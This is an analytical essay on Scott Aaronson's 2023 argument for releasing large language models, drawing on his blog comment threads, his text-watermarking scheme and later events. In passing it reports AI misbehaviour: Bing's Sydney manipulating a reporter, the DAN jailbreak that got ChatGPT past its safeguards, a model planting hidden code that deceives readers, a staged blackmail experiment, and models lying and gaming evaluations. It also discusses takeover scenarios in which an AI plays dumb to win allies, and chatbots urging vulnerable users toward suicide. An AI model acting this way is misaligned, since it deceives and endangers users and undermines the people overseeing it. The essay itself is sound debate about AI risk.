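# Scott Aaronson's "Should GPT exist?" and the case for releasing large language models

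## The essay, its occasion and the opponents it answers

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that learn to predict text and can then converse, write and reason in words. GPT is OpenAI's series of LLMs, made famous by ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI opened to the public in late 2022. On 22 February 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published the essay *Should GPT exist?* on his personal blog, arguing that, for now, such systems should exist. Readers left more than two hundred comments, which include some of the best criticism of the essay, and Aaronson replied to many of them.

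### A quantum theorist at OpenAI

Aaronson teaches at the University of Texas at Austin and is known for his work in quantum complexity theory, which studies what quantum computers can and cannot do efficiently. He told Daniel Filan, the host of a podcast on AI safety, that OpenAI approached him in the spring of 2022 because people there read his blog. They wanted him to take a year off to think about the foundations of AI safety. He doubted at first that he was the right person, because he had studied AI for only a year or two in graduate school before leaving it for a field with cleaner mathematics. But GPT had amazed him, and AI safety had long looked to him like philosophy without experiments but now had real systems to learn from.

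Aaronson's main project was a way to tell whether a text came from GPT. Trolls on his blog had been impersonating people, and he saw that GPT would make this much easier, along with propaganda, spam and cheating on term papers. An LLM writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It gives every candidate a probability, and a random draw picks the next token. Aaronson's watermark replaces that draw with a pseudorandom one that depends on a secret key. The results look random to users but favour certain runs of tokens. Anyone with the key can score a text for those runs and, if the text is long enough, show with high confidence that the model wrote it.

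Aaronson explained the watermarking rule to Filan aloud. For each candidate token i, the key produces a number rᵢ between 0 and 1, and the program picks the candidate with the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave it. To anyone without the key, candidate i still appears with probability exactly pᵢ, so the writing gets no worse. The detector needs neither the prompt nor the probabilities. It adds up log(1/(1 − rᵢ)) over the text, and watermarked text scores higher on average. The number of tokens it needs grows as (1/δ²) × log(1/α), where δ is the average entropy per token (roughly, how unpredictable the text is) and α is the tolerated chance of error. A list of the first 200 primes is so predictable that it can carry almost no watermark.

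Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, credits Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner, the OpenAI colleague who built and tested his scheme, with largely solving text watermarking. OpenAI never put it into ChatGPT. Aaronson recounted in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* (August 2026) that the company's leaders worried mostly that customers would dislike the idea and leave for a competitor. Google DeepMind built a similar system, SynthID, into its Gemini models, but tightly restricted who could run the detector. *Position* (2025), a paper on the slow adoption of watermarks, could name no other deployed system. According to Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*, new rules under the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026 and require companies to mark AI-generated text. BLOPIG's *Claude now watermarks its text* reports that on 11 August Anthropic announced a watermark for every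 Claude model released after 2 August, using a descendant of Aaronson's scheme. Determined users can still remove the mark, for instance by translating the text into French and back.

### February 2023

When the essay appeared, a hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT, which Aaronson describes as the fastest product launch in the history of the Internet. Microsoft had just added a chat mode to its search engine Bing. The chat mode ran on GPT and was codenamed "Sydney" internally, and news outlets were widely reporting its behaviour. In one long conversation it declared its love for a *New York Times* reporter, kept returning to the subject, and explained why the reporter's wife could not love him as it did. It also became hostile towards a *Washington Post* reporter who revealed a plan to publish their exchange.

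Users had discovered that they could get round ChatGPT's safeguards by telling it that it was in "DAN mode". DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", was an alter ego without rules. As DAN, ChatGPT would explain why shoplifting is awesome, although it sometimes broke character and added that nobody should really do it. The safeguards came largely from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they rate highly. This training was supposed to make ChatGPT helpful and to make it refuse harmful requests.

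The people who had been writing to Aaronson asked what hope there was for GPT-6 or GPT-7 if OpenAI could not keep ChatGPT out of an "evil mode" after all that effort. Even if such a model never turned on humanity, they argued, it might help somebody build a biological weapon. They saw the existing safety measures as band-aids, and as worse than nothing if they made people complacent. In their view, the only measures that mattered were to stop the progress of generative AI or to take it out of public use until its critics were satisfied, which might never happen.

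Aaronson's job was to make GPT safer, and he spends a paragraph or two on that work. The essay's main subject is the more basic question those letters raised, "should GPT exist at all?"

### The argument in five steps

Aaronson's essay moves between jokes, confessions and history rather than arguing step by step. He says that curiosity and wonder are central to his reasons, because for the first time something other than a human being can hold an intelligent conversation.

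1. LLMs have done little harm so far. Aaronson knew of no deaths from ChatGPT, and the worst effects he could list were cheating, emotional distress and future shock, far less than society accepts from cars or power saws.
2. There is a great deal to learn from them. Later models might prove deep theorems or settle open questions in physics, and for answers to all of humanity's greatest questions Aaronson would accept perhaps a 2 per cent risk of existential catastrophe.
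3. An AI able to destroy the world would first be, at some earlier point, extremely impressive. If AI never gets that far, it is in important respects a technology like any other.
4. Bans are costly, because they take government force or a lasting regime of boycotts and shame, and some have misfired. His main example is the campaign against nuclear power, which he blames for deepening the world's dependence on fossil fuels.
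5. So, until we learn more, "we should hold our fire."

Aaronson's conclusion is provisional: he wrote that he disagreed "(for now)" with those who would shut everything down. He needed that qualification because the first step of his argument describes the first few months of one product, and it would no longer hold if the record changed. He was more specific with Filan about what would frighten him. One example was an AI that deceived people for some purpose of its own, copied itself across the Internet and covered its tracks. Another was a measurable trend in ability that, if it continued, would reach a level researchers had already agreed to call dangerous. In that case, he said, he could imagine joining the people who wanted to slam on the brakes.

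### Two camps and a charge of inconsistency

Aaronson divided the critics into two camps. The ethics camp worries about bias, misinformation and corporate greed, and the alignment camp worries that AI could destroy all life on earth. He wrote that the two generally despise each other and agree on almost nothing. But he thought both had reached the same "neo-Luddite" conclusion, that generative AI should be shut down or kept from the public. In his view, only "moderates" like himself were left to resist it.

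He was much kinder to the alignment camp. He found its position consistent, since it holds that GPT becomes more dangerous the better it works. He gave Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most closely associated with the prediction of doom, lasting credit for making people take it seriously, and apologised for having been too dismissive in earlier years. He had difficulty with people who call GPT a defective, overhyped product without intelligence or common sense but also find it so terrifying that they think we must get rid of it. He detected contempt for ordinary users in that position. Its holders seem to think that experts know GPT is glorified autocomplete but the "plebs" will be fooled.

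The charge fails logically because "GPT is not intelligent" and "GPT is dangerous" conflict only if a thing has to be intelligent to be dangerous. Several readers said so within hours. Commenter #16 held both beliefs and saw no contradiction. Commenter #38 compared GPT to social media, which plenty of people think is worthless and want regulated. Commenter #12, who found GPT fascinating and opposed a ban, called Aaronson's description uncharitable and suggested two better ones. Somebody might want to halt all AI research and regard GPT as collateral damage, or might be unimpressed by GPT but still fear a machine that produces plausible nonsense.

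The fullest reply came from Simon (#11), who worked in AI and knew the kind of people Aaronson had in mind. Simon wrote that their quarrel was with the elite. They worried about engineers who come to believe their own creations are sentient, and about companies that flood the market with biased software that harms disadvantaged minorities. This harm can occur even if the software isn't intelligent, as long as a seller overstates what it can do and a buyer with power over other people believes the claim. Simon's account also answers much of the talk of contempt, because the people being fooled are engineers and managers, while ordinary people are harmed as a result.

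Aaronson (#66) responded by asking what, concretely, Simon's friends wanted OpenAI to do differently, and promised to pass on any idea that was "bounded, realistic, and reasonable". That is a good question, but it doesn't show that the critics' beliefs contradict each other. Later in the thread he came close to conceding that they don't, by endorsing an explanation of how a mediocre machine can be frightening. A reader called Tyson (#156) had argued that people go wrong when they judge the risk of the AI system alone, rather than of the system together with the humans who use it; mere autocomplete machines could produce a nightmare once people turned them into weapons. Aaronson (#162) called this extremely well put and a main plank of "Reform AI alignment", his name for an approach to safety that relies on feedback from real systems and takes human misuse as seriously as rogue AI.

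The suspicion of contempt was justified in at least one case. A reader signing as AHD (#20) borrowed a joke about "morons" from the film *Blazing Saddles* and predicted that many users would take ChatGPT for a higher intelligence and obey it. Aaronson (#69) asked for a single example among the hundred million users. AHD (#81) had none, but argued that such people would probably keep quiet until they found each other. The commenter at #91 thought that this attitude would also backfire, because people who hold fluent conversations with a chatbot, and then hear from experts that the fluency is a trick, may trust their own experience and ignore the experts.

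The supposed alliance between the ethics and alignment camps looks even weaker. Simon said the critics in question did not want to abandon the technology. Marc Briand (#118), who described himself as solidly in the ethics camp, said he did not hate the alignment people and was not calling for a shutdown either, because LLMs were clearly not going away. Critics like these wanted companies to sell the systems honestly and deploy them carefully, so an argument against prohibition does not address their position.

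### Briand's complaint and the OpenAI salary

Briand objected mainly to the essay's tone. Aaronson had asked how anyone could stop being fascinated for long enough to be angry. Briand replied that this was not hard for people more likely to suffer from carelessly deployed AI than to gain from it. He wanted the "tech elite", to which Aaronson now belonged, to disavow the hype and teach the public what the systems could not do. He also asked whether Aaronson could stop being fascinated long enough to be a responsible steward of the technology.

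Stung, Aaronson answered (#123) that he had spent the year on the most concrete safety problem he could find, how to make AI text detectable while protecting users' privacy, and had been urging OpenAI to give it more priority. He asked what else he should work on, or whether being a responsible steward just meant agreeing with Briand ideologically.

Briand (#169) apologised for not having acknowledged that work, then made a stronger version of the argument. He recalled the British postmasters who lost their jobs or faced prosecution because a computer system falsely indicated that they had embezzled money, and the app developers who lost their livelihoods when an algorithm misclassified their software. Neither system was intelligent or had any intent to harm. The damage came from people in authority who trusted the output too much, and Briand expected them to trust it more once it carried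 the label "AI". Such harm falls on people with little power to complain, so someone in Aaronson's position might never see it. Aaronson did not reply in the thread. He had earlier answered the accusation that he was doing nothing useful, but not this argument, which bears directly on his first premise because a count of known deaths would miss most of the harm Briand described.

The later history of the watermark does not settle the dispute in Aaronson's favour. The work was serious, and a version of it is now widely used. But OpenAI had the tool and did not release it because it feared losing customers, and Aaronson himself says that Anthropic apparently acted because of EU regulation. Simon had warned about these incentives, and a sympathetic employee with good ideas was not enough to overcome them.

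In comment #70, a reader found it ironic that Aaronson had a hyperactive sense of doom about the rest of life but was calm about the one risk he had been hired to think about. Aaronson does admit in the essay to pessimism about climate change, war and the survival of democracy. He also writes that his OpenAI colleagues naturally reject the case for shutting everything down, "or they wouldn't be working there", and the same selection effect applies to him. He did not reply to this comment either.

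The suspicion is reasonable, but it fits his history poorly. He told Filan that he had known the alignment camp since its early years and had kept his distance from it long before OpenAI approached him, so his doubts about imminent doom are older than the job. If anything, he had moved towards the camp's concerns by the time he took it. His working for OpenAI also doesn't make any of the five steps false. Readers can check the record of harm and the downsides of past bans. They have more reason for caution where the essay depends on his judgment, especially about how much weight to give curiosity against fear.

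## Little harm so far: is that a reason to wait?

Aaronson's argument starts from the claim that, as far as he knew in February 2023, ChatGPT had killed nobody. He asked whether wonder and curiosity shouldn't outweigh fear until some concrete harm reached "at least, say, 0.001%" of what people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. For cars, that threshold is about twelve deaths a year worldwide, though Aaronson didn't do the calculation himself. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Road traffic injuries* (2026) puts road deaths at about 1.19 million a year, and 0.001% of that is 11.9. A newer WHO count, in *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026), is 1.16 million for 2025, which gives 11.6.

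That assumes he meant road deaths worldwide. He told Filan that society tolerates "tens of thousands" of road deaths a year, which sounds like the American figure, and 0.001 per cent of that is less than one, so a single death would cross the line. He probably picked the number for effect, to say that chatbots were nowhere near as harmful as ordinary machines, but it does give readers something they can check.

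The choice of cars as the comparison matters more than the exact figure. Cars kill more than a million people a year and remain legal everywhere, so a toll 100,000 times smaller can't be enough to justify a ban. At most, a toll that size would mean that a clean record is no longer a reason to relax. People aren't complacent about road deaths either. The rate of road deaths fell by 21 per cent between 2011 and 2025 while the world added more than a billion vehicles, and WHO recommends strong laws, enforcement and safer vehicles to bring it down further. Its director-general says that "none are acceptable". The comparison therefore supports regulating chatbots at least as well as it supports releasing them.

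### Crying wolf

Aaronson also worried about credibility. He thought the public would soon stop taking safety researchers seriously if they called every sassy or confidently wrong reply a "dangerous alignment failure" and demanded each time that the company withdraw the model. People would come to hear "AI safety" as a codeword for scolds who want to keep the new toys for themselves, and he expected that nobody would listen when a serious problem came along. He proposed saving the phrase "dangerous alignment failure" for cases in which someone is actually harmed, or gets real help with something like propaganda, cheating or fraud.

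Aaronson's definition of a dangerous alignment failure covers more than he seems to have intended. His list of the worst harms so far started with cheating on term papers, so by that definition ChatGPT had already produced thousands of dangerous alignment failures.

Near misses pose a harder problem. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team on the company's "blackmail exercise", an experiment in which a model resorted to blackmail in an invented scenario. The researcher told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". Aaronson's warning applies here, because an audience that learns a result was chosen for its shock value may discount the next one. But his definition leaves out this experiment, which harmed nobody yet produced the sort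 of early, staged misbehaviour that he elsewhere says researchers need to see. He can keep both his warning and such experiments if his rule covers only the alarming label and the demand for withdrawal, and leaves researchers free to study and publish everything else.

### Could the first harm be the last?

A reader called FeepingCreature (#8) objected to waiting for harm because there might be a hard takeoff, a jump from modest to overwhelming AI capability too fast for anyone to react. The first time an AI actually harmed a person could then be the extinction of humanity, and people who had waited for actual harm before raising the alarm would never get to raise it. FeepingCreature compared them to a boy who never cries wolf and also gets eaten. The commenter hoped to play with neural networks for millions of years and considered a delay now a small blip by comparison.

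Commenter #15 made a related point by comparing GPT to a lion cub that has a violent temper but no teeth or claws yet. The cub's record of biting nobody doesn't show whether it will be safe when grown. The analogy assumes part of what it needs to show, since people already know that lion cubs grow up to be dangerous, which nobody knew about GPT. Still, it shows that zero deaths is good evidence that the current model is safe enough to use but poor evidence about a much more capable successor.

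Aaronson (#64) thanked FeepingCreature for stating the scenario so clearly and called it "utterly implausible". He didn't rule out that AI might someday destroy humanity. But he argued that anyone learning to do anything needs feedback from the outside world, including an AI learning how to kill everyone. The AIs that people know how to build need far more trial and error than humans do, so there should be failed attempts first, and people should be able to see them.

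Aaronson told Filan about someone who had asked GPT to write a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently, in a way that a person reading the code wouldn't notice. GPT wrote a condition named "not five" that was true when the number was five. Aaronson put this at about a preschooler's level of deceit, and he expected to see an elementary-school level before anything worse. He compared safety work to adjusting an old shower that runs freezing cold. If you turn the tap too fast, the water may scald you, but if you don't turn it at all, you learn nothing. Once you feel some heat, you have to slow down.

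Valuing feedback from existing systems is the core of what Aaronson calls Reform AI alignment. His November 2022 post *Reform AI Alignment* borrowed the names of Jewish denominations to contrast his own camp with an "Orthodox" one around Yudkowsky. Reformers also expect bad people armed with AI to become an existential danger well before an AI acting on its own does. They doubt that intelligence alone is enough to take over the world, because a hostile AI would need a stable power supply, ways to act on the physical world and probably human allies, and getting these would take time and leave traces.

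Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on the *AI 2027* forecast, replied under that post (#9). He agreed that people are terrible at solving problems without feedback, and said this was why the Orthodox were so gloomy. He asked how the failures of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, could show which methods would control an agent that might be deceiving its makers. He also thought Aaronson had caricatured the Orthodox. He said they often talked of a takeoff lasting months or even years, and expected a clever AI to get its electricity and allies by playing dumb, seeming nice and then using persuasion or hacking. Both men value feedback, but they disagree about whether the failures of early systems resemble those of later ones closely enough for people to learn from them.

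The computer scientist Boaz Barak took Aaronson's side in a comment (#7) on Aaronson's later post *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (March 2023). He argued that an AI lying in wait has to pretend perfectly until its moment comes, and modern AIs can't do anything perfectly. Image classifiers, for example, still made embarrassing mistakes more than a decade after their breakthrough. This is a good argument against a flawless deceiver, but a deceiver only has to be better than the people checking it. *Foom & Doom 1*, a later defence of sudden takeoff, avoids Barak's argument by predicting that a different and far more efficient kind of AI will arrive abruptly in a world unprepared for it. If that is right, the record of LLMs, good or bad, is not evidence about how dangerous that AI would be.

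Events have favoured Aaronson's forecast about LLMs. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 post about the book of that name by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he wrote that AI models were already lying to people in pursuit of goals and hacking the criteria used to evaluate them. This deceit was clumsy and visible, and it came well before any catastrophe, much as he had told Filan it would. He drew a less comfortable conclusion than he had in 2023, writing that governments needed to be more cautious and that it would have been better if he hadn't needed reality "to bonk me over the head".

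Aaronson never had an answer for the case where the forecast is wrong. He told Filan that if a model turned dangerous without warning, he would mourn for civilization, but that preventing it would have meant halting technological progress for no reason the rest of the world could see. That argument is about what is politically possible, and it doesn't reduce the danger FeepingCreature described.

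### Costs without a victim

Alexis Hunt (#25), who had worked at Google, objected to judging harm by counting victims. Hunt wrote that polluting industries assume everything is permitted until it is banned, and defend themselves by pointing out that nobody can name a specific person they have hurt. Hunt thought the total harm they impose on everyone else is what matters. Cheating with ChatGPT did this kind of harm, because teachers everywhere were redesigning assignments, hunting for machine-written essays and losing confidence in grades. Hunt didn't claim to know whether the harms outweighed the benefits, only that this was the right question.

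Aaronson (#71) distrusted the pollution metaphor. He replied that social conservatives such as Pat Buchanan like to call secular society "spiritual pollution", worse than the physical kind. But spiritual pollution, he said, is in the eye of the beholder, whereas chemists can measure smoke. He asked Hunt which kind GPT was and whether, if there were no identifiable victims, Hunt could at least offer some statistics.

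It was a fair request, and commenters had already partly answered it. Extra hours of marking can be counted at least as easily as road deaths. Tim McCormack (#19) had also given the example of *Clarkesworld*, a fiction magazine that had stopped taking submissions because machine-written stories were swamping it. Commenter #6 weakened the example of cheating, though, by pointing out that rich students had always been able to buy essays, so ChatGPT had mostly extended a privilege and exposed a bad way of grading. Aaronson's reply also did not answer Hunt's sharpest question. OpenAI must have had some standard of safety in mind when it launched ChatGPT, and Hunt asked why the product was still available if it had fallen short of that standard in use.

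Hunt came back to the subject a month later. Aaronson had been asked about an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* he wrote that "one actual major human tragedy" caused by a generative model might persuade him to support a pause. Hunt (#5) thought he paid too much attention to tragedies and too little to statistics. If an engineer lets an AI check the plans for a building and the building collapses, the inquiry will rightly blame the engineer. Hunt predicted that AI would cause few tragedies that could properly be attributed to it, but a lot of harm that appears only in statistics. If so, the harm will accumulate without reaching a threshold based on attributable deaths.

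### Deaths, delusions and lawsuits

Commenter #80 accepted that the death toll might still be zero but predicted that it would rise. Tesla drivers had arguably died because they trusted the car's self-driving software enough to fall asleep, although the company told them to stay awake. The commenter expected that people looking for love would trust a chatbot in the same way, and that some of them would kill themselves.

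Aaronson told Filan that he was planning a post on "fire alarms", events for which people should decide their response in advance. His first example was a depressed person's suicide after conversations with a language model, which he said would probably happen somewhere, given hundreds of millions of users. After the recording, a story emerged of a man who had killed himself following such conversations, and Filan added a note to the transcript.

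But Aaronson hadn't settled on how to respond if AI led to deaths. He said that nobody blames the inventors of the Internet for deaths from cyberbullying, and that perhaps people would come to accept AI's harms along with its benefits too. In the same interview, he also said that once AI had led to someone being killed, it would be morally justified and politically feasible to start restricting the tools.

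Lawsuits over user suicides followed. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* reports that Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024, and that his mother, Megan Garcia, then discovered his relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. In July 2026 the company told Webb and Clayton (2026), reporters at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, that it had reached "a comprehensive settlement of all claims" with Garcia's and other families, which ends a case without establishing what caused the death.

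TechRepublic's *Seven More Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Drove Suicides, Psychosis* (2025) reports that seven complaints in California in November 2025 accused OpenAI of releasing a defective product that fostered dependency. In *Suicides and Delusions*, Burg (2025) writes that ChatGPT allegedly encouraged four people to kill themselves and led three others into delusion. The advocacy group Center for Humane Technology notes that the seven people were between 17 and 48 and that all but one were adults, so protections for children would not have covered most of them.

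The four deaths in the California complaints, plus those of Setzer, the man in Filan's note and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, make seven over roughly three years. Even if chatbots caused all seven, that is below Aaronson's threshold if it means twelve deaths a year, but above it on the American reading. Seven is almost certainly an undercount. The blogger segyges points out in *ai and suicide* that a case becomes public only if it reaches a court or the news, and that official suicide statistics run about two years behind.

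Better statistics might not settle it either. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate doesn't measure whether ChatGPT made them better or worse. Roughly nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide, so one would expect about 70,000 such deaths a year among 800 million users even if chatbots had never existed, and twelve more would be too few to detect in that total.

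The same would be true of twelve fewer deaths. If chatbots talked even one in a thousand of those people out of suicide, they would save about 70 lives a year, several times Aaronson's threshold, but prevented deaths don't lead to lawsuits. Chatbots could just as easily be pushing one in a thousand toward suicide. Direct tests of chatbots' behavior are more informative than either guess, and some of the results are bad. Psychiatric Times (2025) describes a psychiatrist who posed as a desperate 14-year-old to ten popular chatbots, several of which urged him to kill himself.

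The delusion cases also bear on Aaronson's challenge to AHD to name one user who treated ChatGPT as a god to be obeyed. A *Guardian* article, quoted by firestar464 in the forum thread *AI alignment and ethics*, has since described users whose lives were wrecked by delusions, most often the belief that they had created the first conscious AI. This is close to what AHD feared, though not quite obedience to a god, and it supports his reply (#81) that a few months without reported cases was weak evidence. AHD also asked what would have been lost with a slower and better-studied rollout, and could think of nothing except money. The lack of reported harm in the early months doesn't settle that question, because it only reflects what happened under the fast rollout.

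Aaronson can no longer use the premise as he wrote it. In 2023 he could say that people who feared these models had no concrete cases to cite, and now they can cite named people and court filings. That removes one reason for releasing models freely, but it doesn't justify a ban, since by his own comparison society keeps technologies with a far higher toll and makes them safer. Anyone who wants a ban because of these deaths still has to show that the harm outweighs the good and that no milder measure would prevent it.

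### Stray agents and early warnings

Aaronson's other reason for waiting was that dangerous behaviour would appear early and on a small scale. Willison described an example on 7 October 2026, in a post he filed under accidental cyberattacks. A swarm of AI agents, programs that act on websites instead of only writing replies, had defaced a German wiki while training for research tasks. Willison's best guess was that the same swarm, or a similar one, had made a series of stray edits to Wikipedia's test pages.

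This fits Aaronson's forecast of early, visible trouble. If the damage was accidental, though, it falls well short of what he told Filan would really scare him, an AI that deceives people for its own purposes. It is a mild warning sign, and by his reasoning AI developers should now slow down.

But feedback only helps if somebody notices it, and that can take a while. The Wikipedia edits appear to have begun on 12 May, and almost five months later Willison was still guessing which agents had made them.

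A warning also helps only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's decision not to use Aaronson's watermark, for fear of losing customers, is a discouraging precedent. In a 2022 list, Aaronson wrote that Reformers most fear a "slow-moving trainwreck", in which well-informed people see the disaster coming decades ahead but can't align everyone's incentives to prevent it. In that scenario, waiting for more warnings doesn't help.

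## Knowledge against extinction: the Faust parameter

Aaronson would not have accepted even a small risk without something in return, and he hoped for knowledge. The essay is most personal where he describes how much he wants it. He wrote that people looking for someone else to talk to had prayed to gods who were slow to answer and had listened with radio telescopes to silent stars. Now they had "an alien of our own fashioning", and he found it more interesting because it mixed brilliance with stupidity.

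Aaronson expected far more from a GPT-7 or GPT-8, if progress continued along the curve from GPT-1 to GPT-3. He thought a model clever enough to be terrifying must also be clever enough to prove theorems that humans can't. He mentioned P≠NP, the conjecture that computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, and the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread among the integers. He also hoped to learn the quantum theory of gravity, what came before the Big Bang, and why there is anything at all.

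Ernest Davis, who had worked in AI for 43 years, did not share this wonder and called GPT "piffle" (#55). He had dreamed of understanding thought and language, and GPT seemed to make that understanding unnecessary. He wrote that it was like dreaming of a living garden and getting a parking lot full of plastic flowers (#102). Aaronson imagined the same thing happening to him if a long, unilluminating computer calculation showed that quantum computers have no real advantage over ordinary ones, which would take away much of the point of his career (#108). He would be crushed, but he hoped he would have the wisdom to welcome the truth even without understanding why it was true.

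### What 0.02 implies

Aaronson added that he wouldn't want the answers if the whole human race died immediately afterwards. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe (human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future) that the person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to all of humanity's greatest questions, insofar as they have answers. The name comes from the scholar of legend who sold his soul to the devil. Aaronson confessed that his own parameter "might be as high as 0.02".

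This figure implies a price. Let L be the loss from a catastrophe and V the gain from the answers, both compared with a world that carries on without them. A gamble with probability p of catastrophe costs p × L on average and brings in (1 − p) × V, since the answers are no use to a dead species. At the Faust parameter p*, the person is indifferent:

p* × L = (1 − p*) × V, and therefore V/L = p*/(1 − p*).

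For p* = 0.02 the ratio is 0.02/0.98, or 1/49, so Aaronson was saying that the answers might be worth as much as 1/49 of humanity's survival.

Commenter #86 calculated that a 2 per cent risk to eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths and, after some hesitation, compared this to the Holocaust, an event Aaronson calls central to his mental life. The expected toll was more than ten times as large. Commenter #45 put it at two or three Second World Wars, even without counting future lives. The 160 million is an average over two outcomes, a 98 per cent chance that nobody dies and a 2 per cent chance that everybody does. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths should give L a higher value and accept less risk.

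A proof of P≠NP would not save any lives directly. Commenter #98 thought Aaronson's requests were too modest and suggested a cure for cancer. About 60 million people die each year, so medical knowledge that prevented a third of those deaths would save 160 million lives in eight years, matching the expected deaths from a 2% risk of extinction. That is a better case for a Faust parameter of 0.02 than anything on Aaronson's list, which includes no medicine.

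The figure also depends on whose losses and benefits we count. Suppose 800 billion people will live after us, a hundred times today's population. If extinction costs them their lives but the answers benefit only people alive now, L grows about a hundredfold and the acceptable risk drops to about 0.0002, or one in 5,000. If later generations would benefit equally from the answers, V grows in proportion and the figure stays at 0.02. But they might find the answers without the gamble, since, as commenter #59 pointed out, humans can always try to learn new things as long as they survive. In that case the gamble only brings the knowledge sooner. Aaronson could reply that he had in mind theorems humans would never prove by themselves, though nobody knows how many of the great questions are like that.

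The definition also assumes that humanity will get the answers if it survives, which no AI company can assume. If q is the probability that a surviving humanity gets them, the equation becomes p*/(1 − p*) = q/49. The acceptable risk is then about 1 per cent if q is 0.5, and about 0.2 per cent if q is 0.1.

Commenter #152 thought humanity would probably destroy itself anyway, so that "we aren't really risking much by letting it rip", but this doesn't follow. If humanity has a probability b of dying out from other causes, its chance of surviving to lose anything to AI and its chance of surviving to enjoy the answers are both multiplied by (1 − b), so the factor cancels. Someone with a Faust parameter of 0.02 should still accept at most a 2 per cent chance that AI destroys a world that would otherwise have survived.

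The relevant risk is therefore the risk that a decision adds. Someone very pessimistic about humanity's chances this century can still want to build AI if it adds little to the danger or helps reduce other dangers. But a company that assesses each new model separately can accept too much risk overall, because thirty-five successive gambles, each with a 2 per cent chance of extinction, leave humanity with less than an even chance of survival. Aaronson's 2 per cent was for a single gamble that would provide all the answers together.

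### The risk Aaronson expected

The Faust parameter measures how much risk a person would accept, so someone could have a high one and still believe that AI is perfectly safe. Some readers took Aaronson's 0.02 as a forecast. In his March 2023 post on why AI didn't terrify him, he wrote that Zvi Mowshowitz had asked him directly why he believed the probability was "merely" 2 per cent, though he had never said so.

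Aaronson's estimate depended on the question. He had put the chance of existential catastrophe from any cause in the coming century far above 2 per cent even before AI, because of nuclear war, climate change and the collapse of ecosystems. He expected AI to be involved in any such catastrophe because it would be involved in everything, and he imagined the survivors arguing about how much AI was to blame. He put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction at "around 2%", and thought it at least as likely that the race would play a central role in saving humanity. On balance he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

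So the number he had rejected as a misreading was also his estimate of the risk. If the risk is 2 per cent and 2 per cent is the most he would accept, the answers would barely justify the danger even if they were certain to arrive, and they were not. On the value of knowledge alone, he should probably have said no. His conclusion depends on the chance that AI will prevent extinction. If AI is as likely to prevent extinction as to cause it, the added risk is roughly zero, and even mild curiosity is enough to justify going ahead. He didn't derive either estimate, and he warned that any justification might end in "made-up numbers".

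Commenter #2 called Aaronson's position inconsistent, saying that nobody could reasonably put the risk from AI below about 0.3. The position is consistent, because Aaronson did put the risk lower. But if the commenter's number is right, the risk is fifteen times Aaronson's limit, and he ought to join the people who want to stop. The comment gave no argument for 0.3, so readers could only compare one person's intuition with another's.

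Comment #230 in the thread contains an excerpt, apparently from Mowshowitz's newsletter, whose writer liked the idea of a Faust parameter and would set it "substantially higher" than Aaronson did. The writer would happily proceed, as carefully as circumstances allowed, if the danger were under 2 per cent, and wished it were that low. This writer was more worried than Aaronson but would accept a greater risk for knowledge, so they disagreed only about how great the danger was. Other people's views do depend on how much risk they would accept. A reader called SR (#89) was glad to have machines take over most work, but would stop AI development if it offered a 98 per cent chance of utopia and a 2 per cent chance of extinction.

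### Choosing for everybody else

Commenter #192 pointed out that hardly anyone cares whether P≠NP or the Riemann hypothesis is true. Aaronson was free to set his own parameter at 0.02, the commenter argued, but the average over all people was probably "more like 0.00002", which is a thousand times lower and corresponds to 160,000 expected deaths. That figure is a guess, but the average is surely lower than Aaronson's parameter for the questions on his list.

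Faust staked only his own soul, whereas Aaronson's bargain would risk everyone's life, including the lives of billions of people who would refuse it. Requiring unanimous consent would let any one person block the gamble, but societies don't apply that rule to ordinary technology. They allow cars, for example, without asking every pedestrian to agree. A majority vote would be less strict, but a gamble with a 2 per cent risk of extinction would probably lose that too if #192 is roughly right about the typical person.

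When people asked what right AI companies had to release their models, Aaronson asked who had given earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, electric power and the Internet. That is a reasonable answer to concerns about social upheaval, but not to concerns about extinction, because accepting the printing press didn't mean accepting a 0.02 probability of extinction. Aaronson presented that number as a confession about himself and never proposed it as a rule for OpenAI. It explains why the gamble attracted him, but doesn't give other people a reason to accept it.

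### Answers from a machine

The physicist Mateus Araújo (#9) didn't want the prize. He asked why anyone would want an AI to prove P≠NP, when the point of a puzzle is to solve it yourself. He thought people would be left to gape at the machine's insights, and would probably stop thinking up questions because the AI would be better at that. Even with a benevolent AI, humans would become "NPCs in our own history", like the background characters of a video game. For someone who feels this way, V is zero or negative and the Faust parameter is zero, so they would turn the offer down even if it carried no risk.

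Colin Rosenthal (#77) objected that he was never going to prove the Riemann hypothesis and would simply like to know the answer. Araújo (#83) wasn't going to prove it either, but he was proud of the smaller theorems he had proved, and an AI that could prove P≠NP would find those trivial. He compared getting the great results from a machine to hearing a spoiler for a film. Aaronson (#93) thought that by this reasoning other people's discoveries would be spoilers too. To him, taking pride in a stranger's proof because the stranger is human looked like chauvinism, though Araújo (#99) preferred to call it humanism.

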